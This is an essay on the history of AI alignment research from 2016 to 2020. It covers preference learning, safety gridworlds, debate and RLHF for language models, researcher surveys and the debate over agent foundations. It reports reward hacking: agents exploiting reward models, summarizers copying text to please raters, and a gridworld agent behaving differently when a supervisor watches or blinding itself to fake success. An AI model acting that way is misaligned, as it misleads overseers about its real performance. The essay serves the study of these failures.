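Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on tasks that people can recognise being done well but cannot easily score or demonstrate, such as scrambling an egg. A person watches two one- or two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict these choices by assigning a reward to each moment of a clip. Meanwhile, the agent trains to maximise this predicted reward, which produces new clips for the person to compare.

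If the network assigns the two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

With equal totals, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Elo ratings in chess convert a lead into a probability in a similar way. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

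The method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks with 700 comparisons per task, although the agents never saw the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed: the agents improved a great deal at most games but never got past the first level of Q*bert. In the racing game Enduro, they beat the same learning algorithm trained on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. The group also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward, using 900 comparisons in less than an hour. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

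The method worked badly if people gave all their feedback at the start. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played extremely long rallies. In 2018, Leike and his co-authors described the same weakness, using results from a later Atari paper by DeepMind and OpenAI. When researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it, the predicted score kept rising while the real score collapsed. The learned reward followed the true score closely in some games, such as Hero, and poorly in others, such as Breakout. Leike and his co-authors thought such exploitation was possibly the greatest weakness of their plan.

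"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) often used writing tasks as examples of its long-term goals. One was a fantasy novel, which a user would judge with help from agents that summarised the plot and checked the spelling. Another was a research paper. The evidence that the method could work came from grid-based environments, Atari games and simulated movement.

### Tests of unsafe behaviour

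Leike and colleagues built their 2017 test environments on grids no larger than ten squares by ten. In most of them an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one for each step. In one grid a box blocks the shortest route. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this grid, reports that the direct route earns 45 points but pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can get it out, while a detour that leaves the box movable earns 43. An agent trained only on the reward will therefore trap the box. The hidden performance measure takes off another 10 points for the trapped box, so it gives the direct route 35 and the detour 43.

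In another grid, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, and it can tell whether one is. Leike and colleagues compared this with the diesel cars that behaved differently during emissions tests. In a third, an agent that should be watering tomatoes can put a bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered.

The researchers trained two recent reinforcement-learning algorithms on each grid for a million steps. Both learned to collect the visible reward well, but neither scored well on the hidden measure in the five environments where it differed from the reward. Both also struggled to reach the maximum in the other four. Leike and colleagues had expected the first failure, since neither algorithm had a way to learn what the designers wanted. The experiment therefore gave researchers a baseline to improve on rather than a surprising discovery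 about agents.

On 21 November 2019, six months before GPT-3, OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, another set of tests for agents. It measures whether an agent can respect safety limits while it is still learning. Packt, a technology publisher, counted 18 environments in it.

OpenAI recommended constrained reinforcement learning for these tasks. Suppose an engineer wants a delivery robot that rarely hits anything. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the engineer has to guess how many points to deduct for each collision. If the deduction is too small, the robot will hit things too often, and if it is too large, the robot may not move at all. In the constrained version, the engineer sets a collision limit, such as one per 1,000 trips, and the algorithm tries to maximize deliveries within that limit.

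OpenAI's *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (2019), which accompanied the release of Safety Gym, predicted that training would move out of simulation because interactions between people and AI are hard to simulate. Training on real interactions would make mistakes during learning more harmful. The prediction is consistent with expecting future AI systems to learn by trial and error in the world.

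### Debate and amplification

Two OpenAI papers from 2018 dealt with tasks too complicated for a person to judge unaided, and their methods seem naturally suited to language. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In one example, the systems are asked where someone should go on holiday, and one says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first points out that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument until one system cannot answer, so the judge never has to consider every fact about both places.

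Irving and colleagues compared debate with results in complexity theory. A judge who can check a simple calculation can, in principle, settle a question that would take far too long to answer directly. Suppose one system states how many prime numbers there are below 1,048,576. If the number is wrong, its count for the lower or upper half of the range must also be wrong, and its opponent says which. After 20 halvings only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. With perfect players, debate can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they thought experiments would have to test this.

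*AI Safety via Debate* (2018) tested its proposal on images. Its eventual goal was debate in natural language, but it said dialogue systems were still far from human performance. In the experiment, two agents argued about which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing one pixel at a time to an image classifier that acted as the judge. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% when it saw four. More than a year later, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) cited one further experiment on AI safety by debate, again with images, and noted that researchers elsewhere had begun training systems to find convincing arguments in text.

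Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a simple version of amplification. A person answers questions with the help of a model M, and M is then trained to imitate the resulting answers. The improved model helps the person answer harder questions, and the process repeats. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the idea on algorithmic problems in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) and found that the method learned complex behaviour efficiently.

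### From GPT-2 to summaries

In September 2019, the OpenAI team published its first paper applying human preferences to a large language model, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. In it, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) wrote that most work on reward learning had used simulated environments. Their remark is good evidence of the state of reward-learning research eight months before GPT-3, because the team included three of the six researchers behind the 2017 Atari paper.

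They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Hired workers read four possible continuations of a passage and chose the best, and a reward model learned from their choices as in 2017. A language model trained only to please the reward model can drift into nonsense that happens to score well. To discourage this, the team used the modified reward

R = r − β log(π / ρ),

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the new model gives to the text, and ρ is the probability that the original model gave it. For news summaries they set β to 0.1. A summary that had become 100 times as likely would lose about 0.46, or roughly half of one standard deviation of the original model's scores.

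After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the new model's cheerful continuations to the original's 88% of the time, and its vividly descriptive ones 86% of the time. Summaries were harder, and with 60,000 comparisons the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The workers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even more.

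Ziegler and colleagues told the workers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and checking for copying is quick. The researchers agreed with the workers on only 46% of the choices between Reddit summaries and with one another on about 60%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. So the model had learned to satisfy the workers without doing quite what the researchers wanted, much as the agents in Atari games had exploited their reward models.

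The successor to this work, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), appeared in September 2020, after GPT-3. It used GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers trained their workers carefully, collected comparisons in large batches, and agreed with the workers on 77% of choices between two summaries. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries tended to be longer than the human ones, but people still preferred them about 65% of the time after a correction for length.

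The 2020 reward model uses the same formula as the one for Atari clips and gives each summary a single score, so the method moved from games to language with little change to its central idea.

| Published | System trained | Task | Human comparisons | Before GPT-3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Simulated robots | Eight movement tasks | 700 per task | Yes |
| June 2017 | Game-playing agents | Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Yes |
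| September 2019 | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | Continuing a passage in a given style | 5,000 per style | Yes |
| September 2019 | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | Summaries | 60,000 per dataset | Yes |
| September 2020 | GPT-3 type, up to 6.7 billion parameters | Summaries | 64,832 | No |

### The papers by domain

The table sorts 15 of the best-known machine-learning safety works of 2016–2020 by the domain of their experiments. The last column does the same for the 44 technical works from these years on a reading list by the writer Gwern, *‘AI safety’ tag*. That count excludes news stories, forecasts, literature reviews and general essays.

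| Domain | Best-known works | Number | Gwern's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control and games | *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*; *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*; *AI Safety Gridworlds*; the 2018 Atari paper by DeepMind and OpenAI; the Safety Gym paper | 5 (33%) | 16 (36%) |
| Theory and agendas | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*; *The Off-Switch Game*; Orseau and Armstrong's paper on interruption; *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*; *Risks from Learned Optimization* | 5 (33%) | 15 (34%) |
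| Images | *Feature Visualization*; *AI safety via debate* | 2 (13%) | 3 (7%) |
| Text | *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*; *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 2 (13%) | 7 (16%) |
| Other or mixed | *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* | 1 (7%) | 3 (7%) |

Some of these classifications are debatable. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for example, is mostly theory but includes an experiment on a grid. Moving a few works between categories would not make text a large category. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* is the only one of the 15 works that appeared after GPT-3, and without it text accounts for one work out of 14, or 7%.

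Gwern's list is one person's selection, but it gives a similar result. Three of its seven works on text also came out after GPT-3. Of the other four, two were mainly about the misuse of text generators, such as for fake news, rather than getting a model to do what its user wants. The tool-alignment cluster in Kirchner's analysis includes work on image classifiers and nearly two years of papers from after GPT-3, so it is weak evidence that language had a larger share.

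Work based on machine learning could therefore be central to the field even though work on aligning language models was rare. The formal papers in Larks's 2018 review fit this description, and prosaic alignment in Christiano's strict sense did not require language. A historian who looks only for early work on chatbots would find very little before 2019 and could wrongly conclude that the field had neglected machine learning.

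### Use of these methods in 2025 and 2026

Learning from comparisons is the only one of these methods that became a routine part of training language models. Developers still train reward models on comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to fine-tune language models to score well on those reward models, though AI systems now make many of the comparisons. *RewardBench* (2024) tests such reward models.

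Debate has remained mostly a research proposal. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers how it might support a structured argument that a system is safe, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) continues the theoretical work. Researchers have adapted the grids for newer agents. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* pairs five grids with written scenarios about office and software tasks, including a database migration. Researchers still test control algorithms on Safety Gym's successor, Safety Gymnasium, as in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025).

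## Surveys, interviews and expert assessments

Counts of staff and papers show what researchers worked on, but little about what they thought of one another's work. Three groups surveyed researchers between 2016 and 2021, but they asked mainly about the risks of advanced AI, and none asked respondents to compare agent foundations with machine-learning approaches. Two of the surveys also came after GPT-3. A few people judged the agendas directly before 2020, in a long written assessment from 2017 and in interviews from 2019. Their judgements address the question more directly, but come from far fewer people.

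### Researchers outside the field

In 2016, Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts and her colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines able to do every task better than people would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give research on minimising AI's risks a higher priority, and 12% wanted a lower one. Most agreed that the problem Stuart Russell had described, of machines with the wrong objectives, was real and important, but most also thought it less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI.

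Four-fifths of the researchers surveyed did not reply, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to. The answers still suggest that machine-learning researchers had some sympathy for alignment but gave it low priority. In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano said that a few papers at each major conference now dealt explicitly with getting AI to do what people want, up from none or one. By that measure, prosaic alignment was marginal within machine learning before GPT-3. Agent foundations had even less of a following there. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (August 2019), he said that very few people in machine learning shared MIRI's intuitions about how hard alignment is, or even understood where those intuitions came from.

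### Bensinger's prediction and survey

In September 2017, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote down a prediction after talking to people inside and outside the organisation. He expected at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind to give a probability above 10% to a disaster in which the research community fails to solve a technical safety problem and the future permanently loses much of its value.

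In May 2021, Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 (38%) replied (*“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, 2021). He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research, and the median answer was 20%. He also asked how likely this was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended, and the median answer was 30%.

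The first question was close to the 2017 prediction. Of the 19 safety or strategy researchers who named one of the five organisations, 11 (58%) gave more than 10%. Among the technical researchers alone, 10 of 15 (67%) did. If the true share had been 80% and the 19 were a random sample, the chance of getting 11 or fewer would have been only about 2%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Bensinger suspected that opinion had shifted since 2017, but he also doubted his original claim. He may have overestimated how many people elsewhere shared a worry that was common at MIRI.

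Bensinger later broke down the answers to the second question by employer.

| Employer given | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| Another organisation | 22 | 28% | 26% |
| None | 17 | 45% | 35% |
| All respondents | 44 | 40% | 30% |

The five MIRI respondents were far more pessimistic than the rest, and without them the overall mean falls from 40% to 35%. MIRI employed 17 of the 117 people Bensinger wrote to (15%), so its level of pessimism was probably a minority position in 2021.

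### Who replied

Who chose to answer could have affected these figures. Bensinger worked at MIRI and wrote directly to its research team, but he reached most of the other organisations through a representative. He also thought that knowing he considered the risk high might have influenced respondents. To check whether MIRI was over-represented, he compared its share of the respondents who named an employer (19%) with its share of the people he had written to (15%), and found little difference.

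That check would miss anyone at MIRI who left the employer field blank. The 17 people who left it blank averaged 45%, compared with 28% at named organisations other than MIRI. If those from MIRI matched its average and the rest matched the average elsewhere, about five of the 17 worked at MIRI. About ten of MIRI's 17 researchers would then have replied, or 60%, compared with about a third of everyone else. But the high average may instead reflect pessimists elsewhere who preferred to stay anonymous.

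The 73 people who did not reply matter more. If their average on the second question was 20%, the average for all 117 would be about 28%, and if it was 60%, the average would be more than 50%. Neither assumption is absurd, so the survey is weak evidence of the field's overall level of pessimism. It is better evidence that MIRI differed from other organisations, because non-response alone would be unlikely to produce a gap of 50 percentage points. The size of the gap is also uncertain, though, because the survey included only five people from MIRI.

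The 2021 survey also had no respondents who listed DeepMind as their employer, although Bensinger had asked a representative there to circulate it. It therefore missed one of the largest groups working on learning systems, unless some of DeepMind's staff responded but left the employer field blank.

### The survey of risk scenarios

In August 2020, three months after GPT-3, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed 135 researchers, mostly at organisations working on AI safety or governance, and 75 (56%) replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). These organisations included MIRI, CHAI, FHI and Open Philanthropy, but not OpenAI or DeepMind.

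The survey asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely it was that each of five scenarios was the cause. One, named after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, was a single hostile system that quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Two came from a 2019 essay by Christiano. In one, people accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and in the other, systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about. The last two were war and deliberate misuse.

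Each of the five scenarios had a median probability between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" had 20%. Individual answers varied widely, and each scenario received 70% or more from at least one person. Respondents' median rating of their own confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they now gave the *Superintelligence* scenario a lower probability than in their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues warned that some might simply have come to think other scenarios would happen first. Still, the scenario that had received by far the most scrutiny now seemed less likely to most of these researchers. Many of them had presumably changed their minds gradually over several years, so the answer bears on the period before GPT-3.

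Clarke later reported that respondents had also estimated the total probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The mean was 23% and the median 10%, both lower than the corresponding figures for either of Bensinger's questions. This is surprising because Clarke's question also included misuse and war.

| Survey | Date | Contacted | Replies | MIRI's share of those naming an employer | Median estimate |
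|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | Not applicable | 5% for an extremely bad outcome |
| Clarke and colleagues | August 2020 | 135 | 75 (56%) | 1 of 43 (2%) | 10% for an existential catastrophe |
| Bensinger | May 2021 | About 117 | 44 (38%) | 5 of 27 (19%) | 20% and 30% |

The two surveys covered overlapping groups nine months apart, but their medians differed by a factor of two or three. Some of the difference probably came from the greater number of MIRI staff in Bensinger's sample, though he pointed out that respondents from the other organisations also gave higher figures than he expected. He suggested that the format mattered. Bensinger let people write any number, while Clarke's respondents had to choose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal.

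### Estimates of risk and opinions of agendas

Even an accurate survey of researchers' risk estimates would not show how they rated agent foundations or prosaic alignment. A researcher who thinks disaster is 80% likely might conclude that only a new theory of intelligence could prevent it. Another with the same estimate might expect companies to build AGI with neural networks soon, and so think safety work has to start from those. Someone with a low estimate could still prefer decision theory because few other people study it.

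The scenarios do not correspond to research agendas either. A reader of Clarke's results tried to use them to compare the importance of alignment and cooperation research. Clarke replied that the survey could not support this because respondents were too uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and one kind of research might make several scenarios less likely. The same objection applies to treating belief in the *Superintelligence* scenario as support for MIRI's research.

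*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) does not settle how central prosaic alignment was before GPT-3. Its interviewer asked 17 experts which views in the field were consensus and which were fringe, but avoided the details of particular technical concepts.

### Dewey's assessment of MIRI's theory

The clearest comparison of agendas came from Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety. In 2017 he published his view of what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, the part of agent foundations that tries to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. It includes work on decision theory and logical uncertainty.

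Dewey first set out the case, as he understood it, for properly understanding reasoning before building an advanced system. According to this argument, such a system will at some point be too capable for people to intervene. If its designers lack a satisfying account of how it should reason, they will make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic. Dewey agreed that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfactory and that some plausible mistakes would lead to disaster.

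He put the chance that the theory would apply to early advanced AI systems at about 25%. He knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete description of this kind to find or fix a problem in a real AI system. Like Open Philanthropy's advisers in 2016, he thought the theory was least likely to apply if advanced AI came soon.

Dewey also doubted the theory because few AI researchers advocated it. Given both reservations, he estimated a 20% chance that a mature version would significantly help people build aligned systems if there were little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% because he expected other research to make progress.

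His alternative was to train a system to reason as people do, using their demonstrations and approval. He was about 75% confident that research of this kind, or some other approach, looked more promising than MIRI's theory. He thought this kind of training fitted the AI research of the day and would not require a perfect model of people, since a vague understanding would be enough for a system to predict that its user would not approve of being killed.

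Dewey's preferred approach was prosaic alignment in nearly the strict sense, and he rated it above agent foundations three years before GPT-3. His opinion mattered more than most because he advised on grants. But he acknowledged that his argument relied heavily on Christiano's writing. He also said that the views of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, who included Christiano, were probably his most important evidence of what qualified outsiders thought. Dewey's assessment, the advisers' reviews and Christiano's essay are therefore not three independent opinions.

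He was also cautious about drawing conclusions from the lack of advocates. He believed that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward in philosophy, although few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. He thought this explanation was less likely to apply to MIRI's work on AI, because the reviewers Open Philanthropy had consulted seemed to understand the papers they were criticising. He had also met philosophers who had studied the decision theory seriously and thought well of it, but he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers.

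Nate Soares of MIRI replied that Dewey's summary was decent but put too much emphasis on unforeseen failures. MIRI expected better theory to help with many failures it could already foresee. He compared an early design mistake in AI to the 1970s decision to have the C language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That decision seemed minor but was still causing security flaws decades later. Soares also cited Bayesian probability as basic theory that had proved useful in machine learning.

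Outsiders were more receptive to other parts of MIRI's thinking. Dewey noted that a few prominent researchers strongly supported its account of the alignment problem and its work on corrigibility, and that CHAI was publishing on related questions. Researchers could therefore take their understanding of the problem from MIRI and look for solutions elsewhere, so judging the standing of agent foundations by how often people discussed MIRI's ideas would have overestimated it.

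Dewey still wanted someone to do the work. He thought MIRI's view deserved more than a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his own, and that other researchers were unlikely to replace MIRI if it stopped. He judged MIRI's size at the time to be about right, and Open Philanthropy increased MIRI's funding later that year. That August, Viktoriya Krakovna of DeepMind similarly called MIRI's research somewhat controversial but useful, because it explored a combination of assumptions that no other group did. Five years later, Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, still described it as one of the most controversial approaches to AI safety.

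### The AI Impacts interviews

In 2019, Asya Bergal and Robert Long of AI Impacts, along with others, interviewed five researchers about whether AI would turn out to be safe. Bergal (2020) summarised the results in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*. Christiano, Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave worked on AI safety, Shah and Gleave as doctoral students at CHAI. The other two were the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the economist Robin Hanson.

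The interviewers deliberately chose five people who were relatively optimistic, so the interviews cannot show how common optimism was. This choice also probably excluded most supporters of agent foundations, since MIRI was the most pessimistic organisation. The interviews still help explain why people who worked on learning systems were unconvinced by MIRI.

Gleave gave about a 10% chance that AI safety was as hard as MIRI believed, meaning that any system not designed from mathematical principles would be unsafe. He gave a 20% to 30% chance that researchers would solve the problem without special effort. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, he explained that he expected dangerous failures to show early signs in weaker systems, especially if people were looking for them. He also expected better learning methods to make some of the problems easier.

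Shah disagreed with more basic parts of MIRI's theory. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he doubted that a powerful AI system would behave as if it were maximising a single measure of value, and he had less faith than MIRI in exact definitions of intelligence and in proofs that a system is safe. It seemed to him that a program trained by reinforcement learning acquires a collection of habits that tend to earn reward. If he was right, the idealised agents that MIRI studied would be a poor guide to the systems people would build.

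Neither Gleave nor Shah was confident that existing methods would lead to AGI. Gleave gave a 10% to 20% chance that AGI would need only small changes to current techniques, and about a 50% chance that it would be radically different. Shah gave 30% to 40% for "essentially current techniques". Both nevertheless did machine-learning research, which Christiano's 2016 argument would have recommended because it required only a chance above 10%. A survey asking researchers whether they expected prosaic AGI would therefore have understated support for prosaic alignment.

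Christiano believed that MIRI still doubted anyone could align prosaic AGI, whereas he gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve the problem completely on paper beforehand. He attributed the disagreement to how each side interpreted early failures. He was used to working on a technical problem without success and then seeing someone solve it within ten years, while MIRI's researchers thought their early failures revealed a deep difficulty. He did not see how they had established this, because so few serious candidate solutions had been tried.

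Christiano also thought MIRI had conceded a lot over the previous four years on how to specify what a system should aim for. He and MIRI still disagreed sharply over whether a trained system would adopt that aim. On his account, the two sides had moved closer before GPT-3 for reasons unrelated to language models.

Christiano did not think his optimism was typical of the field. He guessed that failing to align AI would make the future about 10% worse on average, which was lower than anyone at MIRI would say and lower than many others who cared about AI risk would say. He may well have held a minority view of how dangerous AI was while agreeing with the majority about which methods to study.

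Several of the interviewees said they did not understand MIRI's position well. Christiano said that even people in the effective altruism movement who had tried hard to understand it had mostly failed. Shah said that MIRI could probably change his mind to some extent by explaining why it expected AI to improve suddenly. Some critics of agent foundations in 2019 were therefore opposing a view they found obscure, and MIRI's decision to keep its research private cannot have made it clearer. When Shah summarised the interviews for the *Alignment Newsletter* about five months later, he still broadly agreed with his answers.

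### Shah's overview of the organisations

Shah described the field more broadly in *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 1)*, a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast. He warned that anything he said about other organisations would be somewhat wrong, since he disagreed with the usual description of his own.

He described the work of CHAI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Ought much as their own publications did, and said that FHI had no single direction.

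The host, Lucas Perry, asked Shah to begin by explaining MIRI, whose work "may seem most unusual". Shah said MIRI started from the view that nobody yet understood intelligence well enough to know what aligning a superintelligent system would involve. He could describe only one of its two main strands of research, the work on embedded agents, because the other was unpublished.

In Shah's account, only one of the six organisations was built around a theory of intelligence, though some of FHI's researchers had related interests. He called learning what people want one of the most obvious approaches to AI safety, and said that plenty of researchers outside the field were working on it. By 2019, a well-informed researcher could present agent foundations as the approach that needed special explanation. Shah belonged to the other tradition, so his own approach may have seemed more obvious to him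 than to others.

He was more cautious about how much that approach would achieve, saying that most of its techniques were unlikely to work on superintelligent AI and that nobody claimed they would. The second claim was too sweeping, because Leike and his co-authors had said in 2018 that they wanted reward modeling to scale to superhuman agents. But it fits much of the work on learning from people, which was incremental and belongs to machine-learning-based alignment in the broad sense. He described the work on amplification and debate, by contrast, as aiming at a design that could plausibly lead to an aligned AGI.

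## Testimony and visibility: why agent foundations is remembered as dominant

By 2019 machine-learning work had more researchers and formal papers than agent foundations, and well-informed people such as Shah described MIRI's approach as the unusual one. Yet agent foundations is commonly remembered as dominant. People who followed the field have since published accounts of these years, and a few wrote about the balance between the two approaches at the time.

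### Complaints from the time

In 2014 Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that virtually nobody outside MIRI was working on existential risk from AI. Peter McCluskey, an occasional donor to MIRI, recalled the complaint in his December 2016 blog post *The AI Safety Landscape* and thought it had been somewhat plausible. The complaint is good evidence that few people were doing the work, but it is weak evidence that researchers preferred MIRI's approach to others, since that approach would have led simply for lack of competitors.

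McCluskey was writing because the situation had changed. At EA Global, a conference for effective altruists, MIRI had given a talk in 2016 on using machine learning to address AI risk. He found it a bit hard to distinguish from a safety talk by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher with mainstream affiliations. He now saw "no clear dividing line between MIRI and mainstream researchers". He gave most of the credit to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which looked academic enough for people to cite, unlike Yudkowsky's similar arguments. He gave a smaller share to MIRI's own move towards machine learning. He thought OpenAI was also moving in MIRI's direction, though he was very unsure how far, and that Christiano deserved some credit for both shifts.

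McCluskey was judging from talks, announcements and fundraising totals. These probably exaggerated the convergence, since Jessica Taylor later said she had mostly worked on other things while leading MIRI's machine-learning agenda. Even so, McCluskey, a MIRI donor writing more than three years before GPT-3, did not describe a field dominated by agent foundations.

He also noticed that gifts from MIRI's usual supporters had stagnated just as its concerns became respectable. He suspected that donors had given more when they saw two tribes, one worried about AI and the other promoting it. He warned that this would give organisations a perverse financial incentive to describe the field as a contest, although he thought AI risk groups had recently resisted it.

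Researchers on each side also thought the other had too much influence. Shah recalled in 2023 that he had written a series of posts on value learning in late 2018 largely because LessWrong seemed far too attached to framing the task as constructing a utility function for an AI to maximise. Abram Demski of MIRI, responding to a proposal for discouraging side effects, warned that a large body of safety literature might stop the systems of the day from breaking vases but fail badly on very intelligent ones, and so make matters worse. Both could have been right, because theory was strong on the forums, which Shah was complaining about, and machine learning was strong in the formal papers, which worried Demski.

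### Accounts from after GPT-3

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that far too few people were working on alignment, and that many alignment researchers did "blue-sky theory, pretty disconnected from actual ML models". Of the five main lines of work he went through, two were theoretical: the research of MIRI and similar independent researchers, and Christiano's new project, which Aschenbrenner described as an attempt to solve alignment with elaborate mathematical proofs. The other three were interpretability, learning from human feedback, and attempts to extend human feedback with help from AI systems.

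Aschenbrenner wrote that he had seen the field up close only in the previous couple of years, so he can't give a firsthand account of the period before GPT-3. But if he was right about 2023, theory was still prominent three years after language models supposedly displaced it. He also counted the founder of prosaic alignment among the theorists, so his "theory" includes more than agent foundations.

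John Wentworth, a researcher who favours work on the hardest theoretical problems, published a postmortem, *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He compared most alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, and thought this "streetlighting" had mostly won the competition between ideas. This implies an earlier period when it had not yet won, but Wentworth gives no figures for that period and does not say that theory was ever ahead.

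His explanation is a selection effect. In his example, a newcomer called Alice spends months on a hard problem, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, gets small, tangible results, and keeps his funding. After enough repetitions, most people in the field are doing what Bob does, whether or not that work matters. The argument doesn't depend on language models, so the process should already have been operating in 2017. Taylor's experience fits only part of it, because the problems she gave up for lack of progress were about machine learning.

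Wentworth also invents a scene in which "Sam", the head of an AI company, consults two safety thinkers called "Eliezer" and "Paul". Sam adopts a version of Paul's view because it is easier to reconcile with racing to build AGI. The names almost certainly refer to real people, and Paul is already one of the two people worth consulting.

The most detailed account is by Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018, worked on its technical AGI safety team and moved to OpenAI in 2021. In *What just happened?* (2026), he describes a "partial paradigm shift" towards a more pragmatic and empirical approach. He dates its start to around when OpenAI was founded and Open Philanthropy became active in the field, which was about 2015 or 2016. In his account, researchers around 2018 were discussing three proposals for supervising systems too capable for people to check directly: amplification, debate and recursive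 reward modeling. Christiano's amplification got by far the most attention. All three proposals came from people working on prosaic alignment.

Ngo did not see the field from inside a company until 2018. For the earlier years he relied mainly on Christiano's public writing, and he warned that other people had influenced events in ways that left less of a record. He believed, for example, that Carl Shulman had held some similar ideas but did not share them publicly until much later. Relying on published arguments can therefore exaggerate Christiano's importance as well as MIRI's.

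He now works on agent foundations and sympathizes with it. He blamed Open Philanthropy's choices for making MIRI "a small, niche part of the field that it had founded". By his figures, MIRI received about 9% of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money in 2017, or about 27% if the OpenAI grant is excluded. MIRI also had about a quarter of the field's full-time safety researchers in 2018. "Niche" fairly describes how outsiders regarded MIRI's theory, but not MIRI's size.

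Christiano's own recollection is the hardest to reconcile with the common story, in which he was the outsider. In 2023, looking back at his writing on alignment from 2014 to 2020, he said he did not think his views had been extreme outliers. He recalled that people had often pointed to him as a sensible representative of fairly hardcore, traditional concerns about alignment.

| Witness | Year of account | Direct knowledge of the field before GPT-3 | The balance, on this account |
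|---|---|---|---|
| McCluskey | 2016 | Donor who followed talks and fundraising | No clear line between MIRI and the mainstream by 2016 |
| Christiano | 2023 | Alignment researcher throughout, at OpenAI from 2017 | His own views were not far from other researchers' |
| Aschenbrenner | 2023 | None that he describes | Theory still common in 2023 |
| Wentworth | 2024 | None that he describes | Easier work won, at no stated date |
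| Ngo | 2026 | DeepMind from 2018 | The shift began around 2015 or 2016 |

None of the five dates the change to 2020. The two who favour theory describe it as a loss, and only one of them gives a date, which is well before GPT-3.

### Why agent foundations might look larger than it was

MIRI had been writing about AI risk for more than a decade before DeepMind or OpenAI had a safety team, so many newcomers learned about the problem from MIRI's arguments. Some didn't know the source, because they had read similar arguments in *Superintelligence* and had never read Yudkowsky. McCluskey thought Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, had also brought significantly more people into the community interested in MIRI.

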